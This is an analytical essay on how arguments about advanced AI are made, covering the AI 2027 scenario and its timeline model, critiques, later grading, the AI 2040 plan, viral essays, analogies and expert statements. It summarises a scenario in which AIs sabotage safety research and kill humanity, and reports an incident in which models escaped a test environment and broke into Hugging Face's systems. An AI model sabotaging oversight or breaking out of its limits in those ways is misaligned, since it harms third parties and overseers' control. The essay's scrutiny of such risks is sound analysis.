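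A story also explains why events happen. In *AI 2027*, progress speeds up because a company trains its models to do AI research before anything else, and the company is afraid to slow down because China has stolen one of its models. Readers who find these motives believable will also find the predicted date easier to believe, though the motives need evidence of their own.

### How *AI 2027* works

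Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a shorter scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it, he anticipated export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Lifland ranks first on a forecasting leaderboard run by the think tank RAND. Thomas Larsen had founded an AI policy group, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

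They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies, and took comments from more than 100 readers. Supplements give their forecasts for computing power, security, AI goals, when coding will be automated and how fast progress will be after that. A panel beside the story shows figures such as revenue and electricity use, which change as the reader scrolls.

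The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In mid-2025 its AI agents bungle simple errands. By early 2026 a model called Agent-1 makes the company's research on better algorithms 50 percent faster, and in January 2027 Agent-2 triples the speed of that research. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February. In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up 30 times. Research still goes only four times faster, because it depends on more than programming.

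Later in 2027, staff find signs that their AI is sabotaging safety research, and someone leaks a memo about it to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down, and the story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, they carry on. The AIs design successors that share their own goals, superintelligence arrives by the end of the year, and robot factories multiply. In 2030, the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months moving to a safer kind of AI, which turns out to be trustworthy.

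The authors thought the race ending was more likely. They added the other ending partly to show what success might require and partly to avoid seeming more certain than they were. Lifland told Filan that they had also tried to write a hopeful ending in which safety took longer than a few months to solve, but could not make the politics believable. Although the story includes an extinction scene, Lifland put the chance that an AI with the wrong goals would kill all humans below 50 percent, and many of the other authors were close to 50.

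The AI Futures Project counted almost a million visitors to the site within weeks, and 166,000 people watched an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Vice President J. D. Vance also read the scenario. Lifland had put the chance of a response this large at roughly one in ten.

### What detail does to probability

Every added detail is one more thing that can turn out wrong, so a longer story is less likely to come true in full. Yet readers often find the more detailed story more likely. In a 1983 study, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would break. The second group gave higher estimates, because the invasion gave them a reason for the break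 and they treated that reason as evidence that the break would happen.

Take a story with ten steps, each 80 percent likely. A reader who checks them one by one will nod at every step. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten happen is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

or about 11 percent. Steps in a good story are seldom independent, since each helps to bring about the next. If the first is 80 percent likely and each of the others is 95 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole is about 50 percent. But the whole can never be likelier than its least likely step. *AI 2027* has to give its AIs some specific goals, and Lifland recalled that the authors had put the ones they chose at perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

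Defenders reply that nobody should judge a scenario by the chance that every detail comes true. China might steal a different model in a different month, or none, and superintelligence could still arrive at about the same time. If forty different stories each have a 1 percent chance and all end with superintelligence by 2030, the chance of that ending is 40 percent. Lifland adds that a story made only of likely events would also be wrong. If some extraordinary event has a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month, an author who includes only likely events would leave it out every month, even though the chance of at least one such event over five years is 84 percent.

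The reply is sound, but it means the case for the date has to rest on the forecasts in the supplements. The chance of the ending is the total across all the paths that lead to it, and the story gives readers only one vivid path. The project has also invited readers to treat the story as more than an illustration by stating on its site that its goal is "predictive accuracy".

### Stories with other endings

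The team offered prizes for rival scenarios, and a writer named Yitzi responded with *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*. The scenario is optimistic only in that the intelligence explosion is delayed until the 2030s, because a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests hold up the building of data centres.

The AI Futures Project agreed that this could happen and used it to explain its dates. Suppose each of the three shocks has a 30 percent chance. Each one probably won't happen, so *AI 2027* leaves out all three. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7^3, or 66 percent. A world without shocks is still the most likely combination, at 34 percent, while Yitzi's world with all three has a chance of less than 3 percent. A story that follows the most likely path will therefore tend to place events too early, because most surprises of this kind cause delay.

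The blogger titotal, a physicist and the scenario's most thorough critic, also entered the contest. His *Slopworld* describes the sort of future he expects, though he says it is not a forecast. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives policymakers five contrasting futures, including one in which AI's abilities level off. Readers who see five stories together are less likely to mistake one for a prediction. Lifland told Filan that the rival scenarios he had seen were less exciting than he had hoped, and that few people had built on *AI 2027* in any depth.

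### The model behind the date

The supplement on timelines forecast when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task its best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extended METR's time-horizon trend. The authors gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, all the doublings together take

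4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, wherever it starts. Peter Johnson, a commenter, noticed that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI on this curve within a few years. The authors conceded that they had built the curve hastily, but said nobody should apply it to sloths. They said they had relied more on their other method, which estimated when AI would master a set of research tasks and then added time for each gap between those tasks and real work.

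In June 2025 titotal published a long critique of both methods. Lifland and his colleagues replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They admitted that a bug had made the model fit past data badly, and paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. Together, all the corrections to the time-horizon method moved its median for the arrival of a superhuman coder, the date by which one is as likely as not to exist, from August 2027 to November 2029. The corrections also lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

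The team did not change its position on the shape of the curve. They argue that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. That is a good reason to expect the curve to steepen eventually, but the forecast date depends on when it steepens, which the argument does not establish. The team accepted titotal's finding that several curves fit the past data about equally well but give very different dates.

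The two sides also disagree about what such a model is for. In titotal's view, people should not base life decisions on a model that lacks strong theory or evidence. Lifland answers that they cannot avoid the question, because someone deciding whether to start law school already relies on a guess about what lawyers will do in ten years. He thinks even a rough explicit estimate is better than an unspoken one. *The practical value of flawed models* adds that titotal criticizes the few people who may overreact to AI but not the many who do nothing. These arguments are fairly convincing for the law student, since a drop from 55 to 30 percent might not change the decision, but less so for anyone who makes plans around 2027 itself.

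Steve Newman, another critic, questioned the leap from automated coding to superintelligence. The story relies on an estimate that this would take human researchers about a hundred years, and has AI do it in about one, at a peak speed-up of some 250-fold. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job that cannot go faster limits the speed of the whole. For a 250-fold gain, no more than 0.4 percent of the work can stay at its old pace. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that once AIs are better than the best people at every part of research, no human work remains to slow them down. But experiments still need computing power, and Greenblatt agreed that a shortage of it could matter a great deal. He thought much better judgment about which experiments to run might make the same chips a hundred times more useful, but this is a guess about an ability no researcher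 has yet had.

The team no longer relies on time horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that the uplift is now 2 and that the amount above 1 doubles every five months. He expects the uplift to be about 20 when a company would sooner give up its human programmers than its AI. Growing from 1 above the baseline to 19 takes log2(19), or about 4.2, doublings, which is 21 months from August 2026, in the spring of 2028. Nobody knows the present uplift well, however. METR measured at most 1.2 in a study that it thinks came out too low, while Anthropic's staff put their own at 4. The same calculation gives the spring of 2029 if the uplift is now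 1.2 and the autumn of 2027 if it is 4.

### How people read the title

Many readers took the title of AI 2027 to mean that AGI would arrive in 2027. Its authors meant that 2027 was the most likely single year. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out, and Lifland's was 2031. In November 2025 the team added a note at the top of the site saying they did not know when anyone would build AGI.

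The misreading caused trouble when they updated their forecasts. In January 2026 the *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and other newspapers followed. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that reporters had compared the old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated the delay. Some had also mistaken Lifland's numbers for Kokotajlo's. The forecasts had still changed considerably, with Kokotajlo's median moving to the end of 2030 and Lifland's to the start of 2035. Both moved their dates earlier in the spring, and slightly earlier again in August.

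The team admits that it did not display its medians prominently. The story form made this worse, because moving a plot by a year means rewriting it, which takes far longer than changing a parameter in a model. Lifland told Filan that this was one reason they left the story's dates mostly alone while they worked on the forecasts. He does not entirely regret the title, because he thinks many readers rightly concluded that AGI could arrive soon.

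### How the predictions have held up

Because the story has dates and numbers, anyone can check it, and its authors have done so twice. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) put progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put it at 70 to 90 percent.

| Subject | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
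| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's margin over American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China's distance behind the leader, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months on one index |
| China merges its companies' AI research | Begins mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

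The story was most accurate about what AI would do and least accurate about how people would respond. Its chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", described events well, but the next, "China Wakes Up", did not. The authors count public concern about AI as their biggest error, because the poll they had chosen to track barely moved. Politics and public opinion drive much of the plot from 2027 on, so the same weakness could affect the rest of the story.

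The headline percentages deserve some caution because they depend on what the authors chose to count and how they averaged it. Averaging the February results differently gives 75 or 84 percent instead of 65. Before the August grading, the authors removed some older predictions, including the mid-2025 coding scores, which had been among the worst misses, so part of the improvement may come from the change of list. Time horizons suggest a longer delay. A central run of the original model had AI completing three-week tasks 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, while in November the best models completed tasks of about one week only half the time.

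Even at three quarters of the predicted pace, events have followed the scenario much more closely than most people expected in April 2025. FutureSearch's forecasters, who had studied the team's models before publication, found the scenario far-fetched and predicted slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention. A year later, one of them wrote that many of its specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. The passage from automated coding to superintelligence and disaster, which made the scenario famous, is still untested. At 75 percent of the predicted pace, fully automated coding would arrive in mid-2027 by the authors' own arithmetic.

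### From prediction to proposal

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published another year-by-year story, *AI 2040: Plan A*, this time about what its six authors think governments should do. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look*, that the delay would give society more time to prepare.

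*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) tells a story that assumes America makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it benefits from doing so. America and China take control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them all to data centres that both can inspect. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of the chips. They assume that China hides the rest and trains a secret military AI on them, and calculate that this project would need more than a decade to become decisive, which limits how long the two countries can safely delay stronger AI. In the mid-2030s both countries stop at AIs about as able as the best human experts, keep them in guarded data centres and use them to work on making stronger systems safe.

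Most economists would consider this slow path extremely fast. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. For readers who find such growth hard to believe, Alexander points to a supplement on economics, one of more than a dozen that accompany the plan.

Semafor reported that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, dismissed the fear behind the proposal. A more sympathetic reader in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* wondered who it was for, since politicians would find much of it too strange to be persuasive. Alexander says the authors had the same worry and kept the question of how to share out the galaxies in an epilogue to avoid putting off policymakers in Washington.

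TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained* reports that the authors give the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. They give an all-out race a 25 to 50 percent chance. Low odds are a weaker objection to a plan than to a forecast, because governments can raise them by choosing to act. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that would probably not listen.

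## Demonstrations, personal accounts and comparisons

Some writers use scenarios, asking readers to believe in events that have not happened yet. Others start from something that has happened, such as a result AI has produced or a change in their own work, or compare advanced AI with an event readers already know. Their arguments all reason from one case to another, so it matters how alike the two cases are.

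### From one result to general ability

Black (2026), in *I, for One, Welcome Our Shirt-Folding Overlords*, describes talking at a friend about AI for fifteen minutes, until the friend said he sounded like a religious convert. Black, a comedian, finds it compelling that AGI "is either here or almost here" because of recent news from mathematics. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Black admits he had never known what the hypothesis was, but a reader can judge how hard a problem is without understanding it, from how long the best people have failed to solve it.

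A single new proof like this can refute a sweeping denial, such as the claim that AI only rearranges what people have already written. Showing that AI is general, meaning that it can do almost all mental work, is much harder. How far one proof should move a reader toward that view depends on how likely the proof would have been if AI were not general. Suppose a reader starts with a one in five chance that current AI is general, which is odds of 1 to 4. If a general AI is twice as likely as a narrower one to produce the proof, the odds become 2 to 4, or a one in three chance. If it is ten times as likely, the odds become 10 to 4, or a 71 percent chance.

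Mathematics probably belongs nearer the lower figure. A computer can check a formal proof, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempts without a person marking them, and a system could become superb at proofs while remaining mediocre elsewhere. However, some of this year's results came from general-purpose models, which, unlike a chess program, can also write software and answer medical questions. In METR's November tests, which are a more direct check, models able to do a week's programming could not design a useful evaluation.

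Reports of such results also tend to become exaggerated as they spread. In *What the Hell Happened This Week?*, Josh of Arc (2026) recounts how reports circulated on X in September that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. The people involved then clarified that the model had found something new but had not solved the full problem. According to the story, 10,000 AI agents also worked for 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they used 880,000 hours of machine time, or about a century, which "solved in 88 hours" does not suggest. Black reports that Altman claims "super-intelligence" for AI in mathematics, and people repeating the claim can easily leave out "in mathematics".

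AI programming tools offer a more modest demonstration that lay readers can try for themselves. In January 2025 the screenwriter John August, who calls himself barely a programmer, typed a description of some screens and buttons and within seconds had an app he could run on his phone. In *Something's Coming*, August (2025) reasoned that such tools might triple a skilled programmer's output, and that an employer might then keep only a third of its programmers. He thought the same reasoning applied to nearly any knowledge work. The app is good evidence for the first step of this argument, but the later steps depend on how much more software people would buy if it were cheaper and how closely other work resembles programming.

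A real incident can serve as a demonstration of danger. In July 2026 OpenAI's models left the environment in which the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) reports observers' view that this was the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared. Many people called it a "warning shot", and researchers have since used it in a message test. The immediate harm was limited, so the warning depends on people imagining the same behaviour in a hospital or a power grid.

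OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes how the company first treated the event as a security matter and later concluded that its models had used unintended methods to solve hard tasks. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. The incident is therefore strong evidence that a capable AI can pursue an assigned task by unacceptable means and get past the limits set for it. It is much weaker evidence that AI wants freedom or power, the motives that films have taught people to associate with an AI's escape.

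### The "it does my job" essay

On 9 February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant, published a 5,000-word essay called "Something Big Is Happening" on his blog and soon shared it on X. By the morning of 12 February it had 73 million views there, according to *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), which cautions that X's counts are not always reliable. robertyjlai (2026), in *Something Big Is Happening*, gives 87 million for late June, so about five sixths of the views came in the first few days. Probably few viewers read to the end. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* reported 53,000 likes when the essay had 33 million views, or one like for every 620 views.

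In *Something big is happening in AI*, the shorter version published by Fortune, Shumer (2026) tells readers that he is giving them the honest account he has kept from friends and family. He writes that people in technology are "not making predictions" but reporting what has already happened to them. He describes an app to the AI in plain English and leaves for four hours. In that time, he says, the AI writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through it and fixes what it dislikes. He calls the result "usually perfect". He says lawyers, accountants and doctors are about to have the same experience, within one to five years according to the people building the systems.

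Shumer addresses readers' most likely objection, that they tried AI and found it unimpressive. He writes that they were probably using an old or free version, and that the free version is over a year behind. This was a fair point about many readers, but it also makes his claim harder to refute, because he can blame any disappointing experience on the wrong model.

Fortune's version left out or softened some of the boldest claims. *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the original as saying that less than one year was more likely than one to five. Fortune's version has "I see more disruption, and soon" instead. The excerpts that robertyjlai translated include two more passages missing from Fortune's version. In one, Shumer credits the newest model with something that felt like judgment and taste. In the other, he writes that the people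 building AI believe an intelligence explosion has begun. These passages make the strongest connection between a good week of programming and advanced AI.

Much of the criticism concerned reliability. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Marcus objected that Shumer gave no data on how often the AI fails, and that he cited METR's time horizons without mentioning that they are set at a 50 percent success rate. METR soon afterwards estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models that had impressed Shumer. A person would take far longer than that to write tens of thousands of lines of code, so Shumer's "usually perfect" goes well beyond what METR measured. Shumer's account and METR's estimate can both be right if his apps were long but routine, or if he judged them by how they looked and not by how secure the code was.

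Marcus also pointed to an earlier METR study in which some programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The writer of any essay of this kind can therefore be honest and still be wrong about what he reports. Other users had mixed results too. Marcus cited the journalist Kelsey Piper, who sometimes found Claude's coding tool perfect but once watched it replace recordings she had specially obtained with AI-generated sounds that were all slightly wrong. Marcus conceded that something had changed, and that people could leave the newest systems to work alone more than before.

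Even if Shumer's account is accurate, it comes from the occupation where AI had advanced furthest. Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, argues that coding came first because bad code often fails to run and programs can test the rest automatically, which lets companies train coding agents at scale. No similar test exists for a legal argument or a treatment plan. The most enthusiastic programmers also tend to work alone or at young companies, where they don't have to deal with old systems or compliance departments. Kahn still expects AI to transform knowledge work by 2029, so he and Shumer disagree mainly about how soon and how completely it will take over jobs.

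The best evidence for Shumer's claims came from GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experts compare AI and human work on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. According to Kahn, the best models of late 2025 matched the experts across a wide range of tasks. He discounts this result because the experts agreed with each other's verdicts only 71 percent of the time, and OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with them 66 percent of the time. He infers that a company relying on such checks might pass bad work in a third of cases. That inference is too strong, because judges disagree most when two pieces of work are about equally good, which is when the choice matters least. The low agreement does show that it would be harder to train AI on such verdicts than on code.

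How Shumer wrote the essay supports Kahn better than the statistics do. According to TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M view AI essay* (2026), he fed Claude years of AI essays, talked his ideas through aloud for an hour and went back and forth with the model for hours. He then wrote a first draft himself and returned to Claude for criticism and wording. By his own account, he no longer needed to collaborate this closely with AI when programming.

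Vredenburgh and Wong (2026), in *Will AI replace coders…*, question whether ability leads to replacement. They give the example of virtual reality, which technology leaders once expected to change office work. Most companies never adopted it widely, partly because it did not solve a pressing problem for them. Wong knows this difficulty first-hand because she sells virtual reality headsets to businesses for Meta. The example shows that adoption can fail, though programmers took up AI far faster than offices took up headsets. In interviews, coders worried about becoming "babysitters" who check work they no longer feel is theirs, so Shumer's readers might face more than job losses. Reactions also differ by trade. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told Fortune that artists, who see a prompt turn straight into a finished picture, have real reasons to feel differently about AI.

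Shumer's essay advises readers to pay $20 a month for a better model, follow him on X, practise for an hour a day and save money, because the "window" in which early users have an advantage will soon close. In *I love LLMs, I hate hype*, geohot (2026), an enthusiastic user of AI, rejects all talk of closing windows and of falling hopelessly behind as untrue and designed to make people feel bad. There is also some tension within the advice, since a head start is of little use if AI will soon be better at whatever a worker retrains for, and a lasting head start would mean that AI is behaving like an ordinary tool. Shumer partly answers this by pointing readers towards work that AI will be slower to displace, such as jobs that depend on long-built trust, physical presence or legal responsibility. He says that such work delays displacement but protects nobody permanently.

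In *The "world" according to AI pushers*, Nahman describes reading the essay in bed with a tightening chest, before learning that Shumer had a history of exaggerating what his models could do. Shumer later said he had not been trying to scare people. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed with him that AI can do long, complex tasks at record speed, but called his tone irresponsible. Shumer's essay probably reached so many people largely because of that tone, since METR had published more careful evidence on the same subject for almost a year without drawing as large an audience.

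### What a comparison carries across

In his first line, Shumer asks readers to think back to February 2020, before offering any evidence about AI. Such a comparison carries over some features of the familiar case and leaves out others. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review by Matthijs Maas, lists 55 comparisons for AI and what each emphasises to policymakers. Calling AI a tool draws attention to reliability and engineering, while calling it "alien" suggests something people cannot understand and that may deceive them.

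Such choices can influence opinion, but usually not by much. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. A majority in both groups still preferred policing. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked Americans for their own metaphors for AI. They collected about 12,000 between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most into 20 groups, including tool, brain, god and thief. The metaphors became 34 percent more human-like over the period. Together, the choice of metaphor and the qualities it implied explained about a fifth of the differences in how much people trusted AI. This is a correlation, and people who already distrust AI may be more inclined to call it a thief. Separating cause from effect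 requires experiments such as *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), which give readers texts that differ in wording.

Researchers have paid less attention to the language of AI safety. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* (2025) found no academic analysis of terms such as "guardrails". It also reports a remark by Jack Stilgoe about a headline in which Amodei warned that AI without guardrails could be on a dangerous path. Stilgoe asked whether we shouldn't move to a different path if this one is dangerous.

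The table lists what readers would naturally infer from five common comparisons. Writers who use these comparisons do not always intend every inference.

| Comparison | Speed | Control | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid in February 2020 | Weeks | Nobody has it | Prepare yourself and your family |
| Industrial Revolution | Decades | Spread across many owners and markets | Retraining, labour law, sharing the gains |
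| Nuclear weapons | A breakthrough, then a race | A few governments | Treaties, inspections, limits on materials |
| Second intelligent species | Unspecified | Passes to the more intelligent species | Do not create it, or make sure it serves people |
| "Country of geniuses in a datacenter" | A century of research in a decade | Unclear, since countries govern themselves but data centres have owners | National security policy |

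The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared AI to early Covid more than a year before Shumer did, and August passed the comparison on to his readers in January 2025. He pointed out that the *New York Times* had hardly put the virus on its front page three weeks before schools closed. The comparison explains well how specialists can see something coming while everyone else carries on as normal, but it is a poor guide to speed. In many places early Covid cases doubled about every three days, or seven times in three weeks. At the rates METR has measured, AI's time horizon takes between two and four years to double seven times. The comparison also doesn't show how far along AI is, since people could make it just as easily in January 2025 as in February 2026.

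Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objects that a virus spreads regardless of institutions, whereas AI reaches people through markets, regulation, purchasing departments and liability rules. Each of these can slow it down and gives someone the power to decide. Choosing February 2020 as the comparison also relies on hindsight. Health officials also gave urgent warnings about swine flu in 2009, which turned out much milder than they had feared, but nobody asks readers to recall that case.

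Both sides compare AI to the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky used it to gauge how much transformative AI would change. Shumer's critics find it reassuring, and Kahn cites Connor Boyack, who runs a think tank in Utah and argues that every technological revolution has created more jobs than it destroyed in the long run. Quillette's *Keep Calm and Adapt* (2026) likewise places Shumer's essay in a long history of fear about new technology. Shumer replies that earlier machines replaced particular skills and left people others to move into, while AI is improving at all mental work at once. If he is right, the comparison doesn't support the critics' reassurance about jobs. By many historians' estimates, British workers' wages also lagged well behind output for decades in the early nineteenth century, so even if the precedent holds, workers could spend most of their careers watching the gains go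 to other people.

**Nuclear weapons.** *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes nuclear precedents as dominant in proposals for governing AI, especially those concerned with catastrophe and international security. The comparison is based on consequences, and *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) emphasises irreversible failures and knowledge with both peaceful and hostile uses. Critics answer that a nuclear weapon is a narrow military device, while AI has uses throughout the economy. A government can accept limits on warheads much more easily than limits on AI, because giving up warheads does not harm its hospitals or software companies.

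The comparison between AI and nuclear technology works better for making AI than for containing it. Training a leading model takes scarce chips and enormous buildings, which inspectors can count much as they count equipment for enriching uranium. The AI 2040 plan depends on this. But unlike uranium, a finished model costs almost nothing to copy once someone releases or steals it.

**A second intelligent species.** In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell compared humans living alongside more intelligent machines to gorillas, whose ancestors gave rise to the human line and whose survival now depends on human choices. He called this the "gorilla problem". People do not hate gorillas, so the comparison helps readers picture Bostrom's point that AI could be dangerous without malice, though it doesn't indicate when such AI might arrive. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, the neuroscientist Terrence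 Sejnowski made a related comparison, writing that it was as if a space alien had suddenly begun to talk to us (quoted in Mitchell, 2024, *The metaphors of artificial intelligence*).

People design and train AI systems and decide when to switch them on, whereas gorillas had no such control over human beings. Humans also evolved through competition for food and territory, which AI did not, and several companies sell AI as a product. Russell bases his remedy on the first difference. He wants developers to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and so have reason to ask and to accept correction. How reassuring that difference is depends on how reliably developers get the behaviour they intend, and the Hugging Face incident is a reason not to be complacent about that.

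**A country of geniuses.** Black assures his readers that the people who use this phrase "don't mean that figuratively", since a company can run as many copies of its AI as it has computers for. August likewise imagined a million copies of one Nobel-level AI working in parallel. A million copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, however, which a million different people would not. If n advisers make errors that correlate with one another by an amount r, averaging their opinions is worth only as much as consulting

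n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent advisers. With a million copies and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is about two, and with a correlation of 0.1 it is about ten. Sharing out a task is different. Copies that search different parts of a large problem can all be useful, as the September work on Navier–Stokes suggests, provided there is a reliable way to recognise a good answer when one of them finds it. Many questions in medicine or politics offer no such check, and an answer may have to wait for a trial that takes years, however many geniuses are waiting for the result. Amodei's 2024 essay acknowledges such delays.

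The word "country" also affects who seems to be responsible. A foreign power makes its own decisions, and governments respond to it with intelligence agencies and defence budgets. The geniuses in Amodei's image run on computers in a company's building, and the company assigns their work and can turn them off. A reader who thinks of them as a country may overlook the simpler option of regulating that company.

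## Calling on experts, and what experts believe

Few readers can judge whether METR fitted the right curve to its data, or how often a million copies of one AI would make the same mistake, so writers who want to persuade them often report what people with relevant training believe. Shumer told his readers what the builders of AI expect, and the headline on Croxton's article in Defense One relies entirely on what "experts say".

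Relying on experts is reasonable, and everyone who crosses a bridge relies on the engineers who designed it. Expert opinion is good evidence if the experts are competent on the exact question, formed their views independently, mostly agree and have been right about similar questions before.

Readers can easily overlook whether experts formed their opinions separately. Suppose a reader thinks a danger has a 50 percent chance of being real, and that an expert is twice as likely to warn of it if it is real as if it is not. One warning moves the odds to 2 to 1. Five warnings from experts who each examined separate evidence move them to 2^5 to 1, or 32 to 1, a probability of 97 percent. If four of the five are only repeating the first, the odds stay at 2 to 1, or 67 percent, however famous the four are.

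Bridge engineers meet all of these conditions well because they have tested their methods on thousands of bridges. AI researchers have no such record on the question that matters most here, since nobody has yet built a superintelligence, and they meet the other conditions only in part.

### Three statements for experts to sign

In its open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then about two weeks old. The institute also called on governments to impose the pause if the companies did not agree to it quickly. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk were among the early signatories. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading company paused.

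People signed the letter for different reasons. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, interviewed early signatories and found few who feared that AI would soon wipe out humanity. Many wanted to slow the race between companies or to start a public debate. Treating every signature as agreement with the whole letter would therefore overstate how much the signatories agreed.

The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, avoided this problem in May 2023 by publishing a single 22-word sentence. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers wanted to open up discussion and publicise how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

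The statement's brevity helped it attract signatories, since each further claim about dates, causes or remedies would have lost some. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent over two centuries could sign it, and so could someone who expects extinction by 2030. They might also disagree about whether a "priority" calls for research grants or a ban. The statement is strong evidence that some serious researchers worry about extinction, but it contains no forecast, so writers who cite it to show that advanced AI is near are adding their own claim.

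The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the company heads who had signed in 2023 did not. More than 100,000 people signed, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Prince Harry. The wide range of names is good evidence of political support, though Prince Harry's signature adds nothing to the technical case. The statement does not specify who would decide that scientists agree, or how inspectors would recognise a forbidden project before it succeeded.

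### Hinton and Bengio as witnesses

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio carry more weight with the public than any list of names. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Days later he estimated 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence", though people who repeat the estimate often leave out that qualification. He won a Nobel Prize in physics in 2024, which brought him an even larger audience.

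Bengio told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that he too had shortened his estimate, from decades or centuries to years or decades. He has since chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, in which about a hundred experts review the evidence and record where they disagree. Unlike a personal estimate, the report gives references that readers can check.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are persuasive partly because they changed their minds when it was difficult to do so. Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work. But both were responding to the same few months of progress, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, so their changes of mind are not independent evidence. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, saw the same systems and reached the opposite conclusion. He has put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1 percent, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies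 AI safety, puts it at 99 percent. Because the three prizewinners disagree, the prize alone is not a reason to believe one side over the other.

Hinton's record is also mixed. He kept working on neural networks through decades when most of his field thought they were a dead end, and he was right. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks that prediction as missed. His knowledge of how neural networks learn did not tell him enough about radiologists' daily work, and forecasts about jobs and governments require a lot of knowledge from outside AI.

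### What surveys say about dates

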